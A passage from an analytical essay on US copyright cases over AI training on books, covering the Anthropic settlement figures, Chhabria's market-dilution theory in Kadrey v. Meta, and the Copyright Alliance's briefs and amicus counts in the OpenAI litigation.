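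On 14 August 2025 the Alliance answered with *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd*. Its main argument is that AI training differs in scale, because developers make complete copies of vast numbers of works and one person can then use the model to produce rival works far faster than any writer could. The post quotes the law professor Jane Ginsburg, who says nobody would call an art student an infringer for sketching *Las Meninas* in private, but AI systems copy "on a massive scale". It also quotes the Copyright Office, which observed that people retain only "imperfect impressions" of what they read. The judge in *Kadrey* rejected the schoolchildren comparison two days after Alsup made it.

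The Alliance is right that the classroom comparison describes training badly. That doesn't refute Alsup's legal point, because he had already assumed an "explosion" of competing works. Alsup thought copyright protects authors from copying but not from competition by books that take none of their expression. Noble and McSherry (2026) defend a similar principle in *EFF to Courts*, writing that copyright should promote "new markets, new ideas, and new creators". But the fourth factor concerns effects on a market, and if the amount of competition matters at all, a classroom is a poor guide to how much a language model will create.

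The Alliance makes a better argument when it quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a former executive at the AI company Stability AI. He says authors published their books knowing that people would learn from them, but not expecting AI systems to learn from them and compete at scale. This responds directly to Alsup, who asked what a copyright owner "rightly could expect to control". But new technology often creates uses that no author expected, and courts have held some of them fair, including Google's book search.

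Another part of the post is wrong about the order. The Alliance writes that Alsup "forgets" that learning costs money, since people buy books and pay for tickets. But in the passage it quotes, he says that readers "may need to pay for getting their hands on a text". He ruled against Anthropic on the pirated library because it had not paid. The Alliance also warns against giving AI companies a special exception for learning, but Alsup wrote that the Copyright Act has "no carveout" for them.

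### Why Anthropic settled

After the order, Anthropic faced a trial in December 2025 over damages for the pirated books. US law lets copyright owners claim statutory damages without proving loss. These usually range from $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, but a court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Alsup had said that bad faith played no part in his fair use ruling but would matter for wilfulness, and the record showed that Mann knew the Library Genesis books were pirated.

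The authors sued as a class, so the damages would have covered every book on the class's list. That list has 482,460 books:

| Outcome | Per book | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum without wilfulness | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The settlement pays about four times the statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement. At trial, the authors could have won less than a quarter of the settlement amount or as much as 48 times it.

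Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) puts the potential damages at hundreds of billions of dollars, but reaching that total would require more than 1.3 million books even at the highest rate per book. Anthropic downloaded over seven million copies, but damages apply per work, not per copy, and many copies were duplicates. For example, Anthropic had five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*.

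Courts do sometimes award the maximum. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026* (2026), the Alliance reported a $19.5 million judgment against the shadow library Anna's Archive, at $150,000 a work. It said the case involved 10 works, but at that rate $19.5 million would cover 130. This was a default judgment, which a court enters when a defendant does not contest the case, so it is a poor guide to what a jury would have awarded against Anthropic.

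### Terms and payments

Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025 and later retired. His successor on the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Some authors had objected that the settlement was too small, overpaid the lawyers or wrongly excluded some copyright owners. She overruled the objections and said complaints about the size were "not grounded in a realistic assessment" of what a trial might bring.

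She did award the lawyers less than the $187.5 million they had asked for. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that they got roughly $101.5 million. That leaves about $2,900 a book before other costs. In August, two law firms she left out of the award appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

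By July authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic's statement on the approval mistakenly gave this figure as the share of authors and publishers rather than of books. In November the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, announced that the first payments would probably go out in the week of 23 November. They cover about 70% of each award, and claimants will receive the rest after Anthropic makes its final payment into the fund. Anyone who disputed the payment for a book by 20 November has to wait for a later round.

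Authors and publishers have sometimes disagreed about who should get the money. In October, the Textbook and Academic Authors Association told the judge that the process for disputing claims was confusing and buggy and favored publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026).

About 350 authors had opted out of the settlement by the hearing in May, according to the Copyright Alliance. That month two groups, of 28 and 34 authors, filed their own suits against Anthropic. They gave up a guaranteed payment of about $3,000 a book for the chance of a larger award.

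### Can AI companies afford to pay?

The settlement shows that one well-funded company could pay $1.5 billion once. Kupferschmid called it proof that AI companies can pay, but it provides much less evidence about the licensing system that the Alliance wants.

Anthropic paid to end claims over pirated books, after Judge Alsup had ruled that training was fair use. The settlement gave it no licence for future training and set no legal precedent. The price also reflected the risk of a huge verdict, so it does not measure what a book is worth as training data. A negotiated licence might cost far less. At the settlement's rate, a million books would cost $3.1 billion, and Alsup found that a developer training only on books would need millions of books for each model.

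His order also left developers a lawful option that is cheaper than licensing. A company can buy a used print book, scan it, destroy the paper copy and train on the scan without paying the author.

Licensing deals are better evidence for Kupferschmid's claim. In *AI Licensing Isn’t the Enemy of AI Innovation, It’s the Backbone*, the Alliance points to companies that have trained models with permission. But it describes them as smaller companies, so their success doesn't show that a leading developer could license everything it uses.

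Anthropic also overstated its position when its deputy general counsel said that Alsup's ruling on training "remains the law today". A district judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and the settlement removed the main route to an appeal. The Alliance had predicted in June and July 2025 that a higher court would correct the order. That prediction will probably never be tested in *Bartz*, although the authors who opted out could still take the same questions to the Ninth Circuit.

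### The unclean hands argument

In *You Can't Steal Your Way to Fair Use*, published on 28 September as the last of four posts on piracy, Kupferschmid (2026) argued that AI developers who trained on pirated copies should lose the fair use defence. He relied on the doctrine of unclean hands, which lets a court refuse to help someone who acted wrongly in the matter before it. Without the defence, the training itself would infringe. That would go well beyond Alsup's ruling, under which Anthropic owed damages for the pirated library but had trained its models lawfully.

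The argument has some support in *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), in which a magazine printed extracts from a stolen manuscript of Gerald Ford's memoirs. The Supreme Court ruled against the magazine and said that fair use "presupposes good faith and fair dealing". The idea that a company shouldn't profit from books it knew were stolen also has obvious appeal.

More recent decisions suggest otherwise. Alsup noted that the Supreme Court had twice questioned whether bad faith has any role in fair use, most recently in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), and that under *Warhol*, courts look at what a user did with a work, not the user's intentions. The Alliance acknowledged in its first post on *Bartz* that AI companies could cite cases giving unclean hands no direct role.

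A strict unclean hands rule would also apply to people whom the Alliance has no reason to punish. In *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), critics of a cult quoted from a confidential training manual that they were not supposed to have. The Second Circuit counted this against them but still thought their use was probably fair. Under a strict rule, they would have lost. Lee's blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), objected for a similar reason to the "sweeping, categorical nature" of Alsup's remarks on piracy.

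Courts can punish piracy without such a rule by treating the download as a separate infringement, as Alsup did, and awarding higher damages if it was wilful. In its October 2026 brief in the OpenAI litigation, the Alliance asked for less than Kupferschmid had. It argued that knowingly using pirated material should "weigh heavily" against fair use (Copyright Alliance, 2026), which would still let a judge find the use fair.

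## Kadrey v. Meta and the 2026 brief in the OpenAI litigation

Two days after Judge Alsup ruled in *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also held that training a language model on books was fair use, this time by Meta. But Chhabria thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would usually be illegal, and he explained how later plaintiffs might prove it. His theory was market dilution, the idea that AI output harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even when no output copies theirs. The Copyright Alliance welcomed the theory in 2025, but the main argument on market harm in its October 2026 brief against OpenAI is about lost licence fees, which both judges had refused to count.

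### Why Meta won

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria recounts in the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that Meta first tried to buy licences. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million, but publishers generally did not hold the rights to license books for training, and only one quoted a price. In spring 2023, after the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books it had downloaded from Library Genesis. It later also downloaded Anna's Archive. Its downloads included at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

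Chhabria found Meta's purpose highly transformative. People read the books for entertainment or education, whereas Llama can translate text, edit emails and write code. The creative nature of the books favoured the authors but carried little weight, and Meta had good reason to copy whole books because a model learns more from them. The authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm. Chhabria considered three theories, and he and Alsup disagreed about only one of them:

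| Theory of market harm | Alsup in *Bartz* | Chhabria in *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces the books | The authors alleged no infringing output | Llama produced at most 50 words and punctuation marks from any book |
| Authors lose training licence fees | Authors have no right to that market | Authors have no right to that market |
| The model floods the market with competing books | Copyright law does not cover this harm | This could often win the case, but these authors had no evidence |

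Chhabria's ruling bound only the thirteen plaintiffs, who had not brought a certified class action. He wrote that the ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful, and that the plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments".

### How market dilution works

Under the fourth factor, courts count only harm from substitution. Chhabria reasoned that a reader who buys an AI-written romance novel instead of a human-written one has substituted one for the other, even if the AI novel copies nobody's text. Earlier courts could ignore this kind of harm because one vaguely similar book takes few sales from another. But a language model can generate millions of books, which could take sales from human authors or keep readers from noticing their work.

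He expected the harm to vary. News articles and gardening guides looked vulnerable because readers mostly want the information. AI-written books seemed unlikely to hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but they might prevent "the next Agatha Christie" from earning enough to keep writing.

Meta replied that competition from non-infringing works is legitimate, and cited the *Sega* and *Connectix* cases on reverse engineering. Chhabria answered that the rival products in those cases gained nothing from the creative expression in the copied code, while a model writes better because it has trained on the expression in books. This answer makes dilution harder to prove, because plaintiffs must show how much more competition the model creates than it would if trained without copyrighted books.

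The authors had barely tried to prove market dilution. They did not mention it in their complaint or their own motion, and one of their experts briefly discussed reports of AI-generated books on Amazon. Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with works like Silverman's memoir, how many sales they took, and how much the copyrighted training data contributed. Meta's expert had found that the release of Llama 3 had no visible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books. Meta bore the burden of proving fair use and had not ruled out future harm, but the authors offered no evidence to rebut its expert.

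The Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) reports that Chhabria himself had repeatedly asked at the hearing whether AI content could flood the market. The US government later dismissed his discussion of this theory as dicta offered "without the benefit of briefing", a point that Sag endorses. The dicta label is fair, because Meta would have won whether or not the theory was valid. The complaint about briefing is only partly right, because Meta disputed the theory at the hearing and law professors supporting Meta had argued against it in their brief.

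### The Alliance's 2025 brief

The Alliance's brief, filed on 11 April 2025, didn't develop a dilution argument either. The Copyright Alliance (2025) mainly argued that judges should look past training to a model's "ultimate purpose", which it described as producing output that competes with the copied works. It also argued that *Warhol* had weakened the older fair use decisions and that those decisions concerned different technology.

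Chhabria rejected the argument about purpose because he saw no sign that Meta had developed Llama to write books that would compete with the plaintiffs'. He added that training a model for that purpose could be less transformative. He agreed with the Alliance that language models use the expression in books and that the reverse-engineering cases therefore did not apply. But he decided those points under the second fair use factor, where they could not change the result.

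The Alliance discussed training licences in one paragraph and a footnote, as part of a passage distinguishing *Google Books*. It called the existence of a market for these licences "perhaps most important" among the differences, and cited deals including Reddit's $60 million-a-year agreement with Google. Chhabria had held that even an actual market for such licences would not matter.

### "Did Meta Just Win the Battle, But Lose the War?"

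Kupferschmid used that question as the subtitle of the Copyright Alliance's *Kadrey v. Meta Decision*, published on 27 June 2025. He conceded that the thirteen authors had suffered "a big loss", but called the case in many ways a victory for all other copyright owners. Most of the post is a list of quotations from the order.

The quotations support Kupferschmid's claim that the loss was narrow. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) likewise reports that many copyright owners had worried about the weak facts in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. But he left out the ruling on licence fees. That ruling did not depend on the authors' poor evidence, and its reasoning would apply to any copyright owner whose work a company uses for a transformative purpose. This omission makes it hard to call the order a victory for "all other copyright owners".

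He discussed the licence ruling on 3 July in the Copyright Alliance's *Copyright Chaos in California*, where he also wrote that many people saw Chhabria's order as a "roadmap" for winning an AI case. He preferred Chhabria on market dilution and Alsup on piracy. The comparison is useful, but three of its claims about *Kadrey* are wrong:

- Kupferschmid wrote that Chhabria rejected lost licence fees "without explanation". The sentence he quoted contains the explanation, which is that counting them would be circular.
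- He wrote that neither judge discussed the legal standard for transformative use. Chhabria quoted the standard from *Warhol*.
- He presented a passage on how models and people read differently as a rebuke to Alsup. Chhabria was answering law professors who supported the authors, and he used the differences to explain why Meta's use *was* transformative. The "hypothetical professor" in the passage was his own example, not Alsup's.

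Kupferschmid also compared Chhabria's treatment of pirated books to excusing a burglar who needed medicine from someone's house. The comparison assumes that the downloading was unlawful, which was the question Chhabria had to decide. He judged the downloads by their eventual purpose, which was training. He said that piracy could still count against a company if its downloads helped the shadow libraries, but the plaintiffs had no evidence that Meta's downloads had done so.

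### The claim about uploading

The Alliance wrote that Meta ended up with "no liability", but one claim was still undecided. Meta had downloaded the books by torrenting, and the software it used can upload pieces of a file to other users while the download is running. An engineer had written a script to stop uploads after each download finished, but it apparently did not stop them during the download. Meta replied that even if it had uploaded something, this did not prove it had uploaded the plaintiffs' books.

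Distribution is a separate right from copying, and neither side had asked for summary judgment on it. Chhabria therefore left the claim open and scheduled a conference for 11 July 2025 to plan the next steps.

The claim is unlikely to produce a settlement on Anthropic's scale unless the authors can represent a class. Even if all 666 copies were different books, maximum damages of $150,000 per book would total about $100 million, and the actual maximum is lower because Meta downloaded some books more than once.

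### The circularity objection

Chhabria refused to count lost licence fees against fair use because he considered the reasoning circular. An author loses a fee only if the developer needed a licence, which depends on whether the use was fair. Ross's lawyer raised the same objection in the Third Circuit.

In *Copyright Chaos in California*, Kupferschmid replied that this circularity objection applies only to markets that might develop. Companies already buy training licences, so he thought the loss was real. He added that judges could be accused of circularity themselves if they denied owners an existing market on the ground that the use was fair.

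Two Second Circuit decisions, which bind Judge Stein in New York, show the limits of this reply. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a Texaco scientist had photocopied journal articles although publishers already sold photocopying licences, and the court counted the lost licence fees as market harm. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher had printed small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead. The court found that use transformative and refused to count the lost fees, because copyright owners cannot gain control of a transformative use by selling licences for it.

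A working licensing market therefore helps copyright owners mainly when the use is not transformative. If Stein agrees with Alsup and Chhabria that training has a transformative purpose, the argument may fail despite a long list of licensing deals.

### The Alliance's brief against OpenAI

The Copyright Alliance filed its brief on 29 October 2026, asking Stein to deny the defendants' motions for summary judgment. The headline of its announcement, *Copyright Alliance Asks Court to Stop Generative AI's Stealing of Creative Works* (2026), overstates what a denial would do. The plaintiffs would still have to win the case, and as Chhabria pointed out, a company that loses on fair use can often continue if it pays for a licence.

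The brief reuses much of the one from *Kadrey*. In both introductions, the Alliance accuses the defendants of trying to "extract categorical holdings where there are none". It again argues first that training is not transformative, and then that even a transformative purpose would not decide the case. The second argument is sound, and Chhabria agreed with it. The argument that training is not transformative is harder to defend after *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, though the Alliance can now cite the Third Circuit's decision in *Ross*.

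The Alliance now gives training licences their own section, and argues in its heading that "robust" markets exist and that market harm counts. None of the brief's headings mentions dilution. The Alliance cites *Texaco* but not *Bill Graham*, which is the more difficult precedent for its position. In this section it also cites seven deals, four for music, two for news and one for images. The news deals are the most relevant, because the *New York Times* is a plaintiff and has sold an AI licence to Amazon, while OpenAI has a deal with the publisher Axel Springer. None of the seven covers books, though the brief later cites an agreement by Princeton University Press.

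The emphasis on licences suits the Alliance's members, and dilution depends on sales evidence that the parties are better placed to provide.

The Alliance next argues that *Warhol* "significantly undermined" the older decisions. It supports this, as it did in 2025, with a study of rulings from 2006 to 2010, in which defendants won every time a court found their use transformative. *Warhol* made a finding of transformative use less decisive, but it did not overrule *Google Books*, a Second Circuit decision that Stein has to follow or distinguish.

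The Alliance's brief devotes about five of its 17 pages to distinguishing *Google Books*, the image search cases, *Google v. Oracle* and the reverse-engineering cases. Chhabria's order in *Kadrey* supports the Alliance's effort to distinguish *Google Books*. He noted that Google's search database would have worked equally well on books full of gibberish, whereas a language model needs good writing.

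The Alliance then argues that OpenAI and Microsoft are wrong to rely on *Kadrey* and *Bartz*. Neither decision binds a New York judge, and Chhabria had limited the scope of his decision in *Kadrey*. The last section, on pirated sources, cites Kupferschmid's post on unclean hands.

### Dilution in the OpenAI case

The book authors followed Chhabria's roadmap. In their summary judgment brief, the Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs argue first that AI threatens "wholesale market displacement" of human-written books, then that OpenAI deprived them of fees from an existing licensing market. OpenAI (2026) replies that neither theory is legally valid and that the plaintiffs have suffered no meaningful harm.

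In October, Stein struck out some of the plaintiffs' evidence, a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones, according to Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. OpenAI had said the study's author failed to disclose a conflict over funding. The author denies the conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion to strike the study.

The Authors Alliance argues that dilution is "ordinary competition" and that the fourth factor covers only substitutes for an author's protected expression. It also warns that a rule made for AI would spread to other technologies. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, also cites an example from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. In that example, *Bridgerton* author Julia Quinn has no right to keep non-infringing AI-assisted romances off the market, even if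 readers buy them instead of *Bridgerton*.

That is correct, but the plaintiffs object to OpenAI's copying of their books, and the dispute is over whether a judge may consider the competition that the copying made possible. Chhabria concluded that a judge may. His emphasis on scale gives judges a way to limit the rule, though the Authors Alliance is right that later technologies might meet the same test.

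CCIA, a technology trade group, also filed a brief for OpenAI and Microsoft. In August, CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice (2026) had already argued in the *Mosaic* case in California that copyright exists to promote progress, "not protectionism", and that training is transformative, and they too had rejected dilution.

Sag, who formally supported neither side, rejects both dilution and lost licence fees as harms. He argues that companies often pay for access or to avoid litigation, so their deals do not establish a broader market. He also argues that nobody can license content on the scale of the internet. But he accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" might count as harm in some cases.

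In a September statement to the court, the United States (2026) backed fair use and warned that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* contrasts this with the Copyright Office's earlier report, which described voluntary licensing markets as developing. The concern about cost is reasonable, but it is about the consequences of requiring licences and does not rebut the Alliance's claim that a market already exists.

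### Did most of the briefs support the plaintiffs?

On 3 November, Harfield (2026) published the Alliance's summary of 52 amicus briefs under a headline saying that a "majority" supported the copyright owners. Two other counts were available by late November:

| Count | For plaintiffs | For defendants | For neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albanese, 3 November | 26 | 18 | 8 | 52 |
| Kang, 20 November | 29 | 19 | 8 | 56 |

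By Albanese's count, the plaintiffs had exactly half of the briefs when the Alliance claimed a majority. The total of 56, which gives the plaintiffs a 52% majority, matches the number that Stein approved on 6 November. Kang took her figures from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that had filed in support of the defendants, so they are unlikely to overstate the plaintiffs' support.

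The neutral category is loose. It includes Sag, whose arguments mostly help OpenAI. Hendrix notes that a brief from the Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency did not advocate an outcome but argued that training licences are workable, which helps the plaintiffs.

The motions were still pending in late November, with oral argument to follow. Sag writes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that Stein's decision will be the first in the Second Circuit on training language models and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims. Chhabria thought news was one of the markets most vulnerable to dilution.
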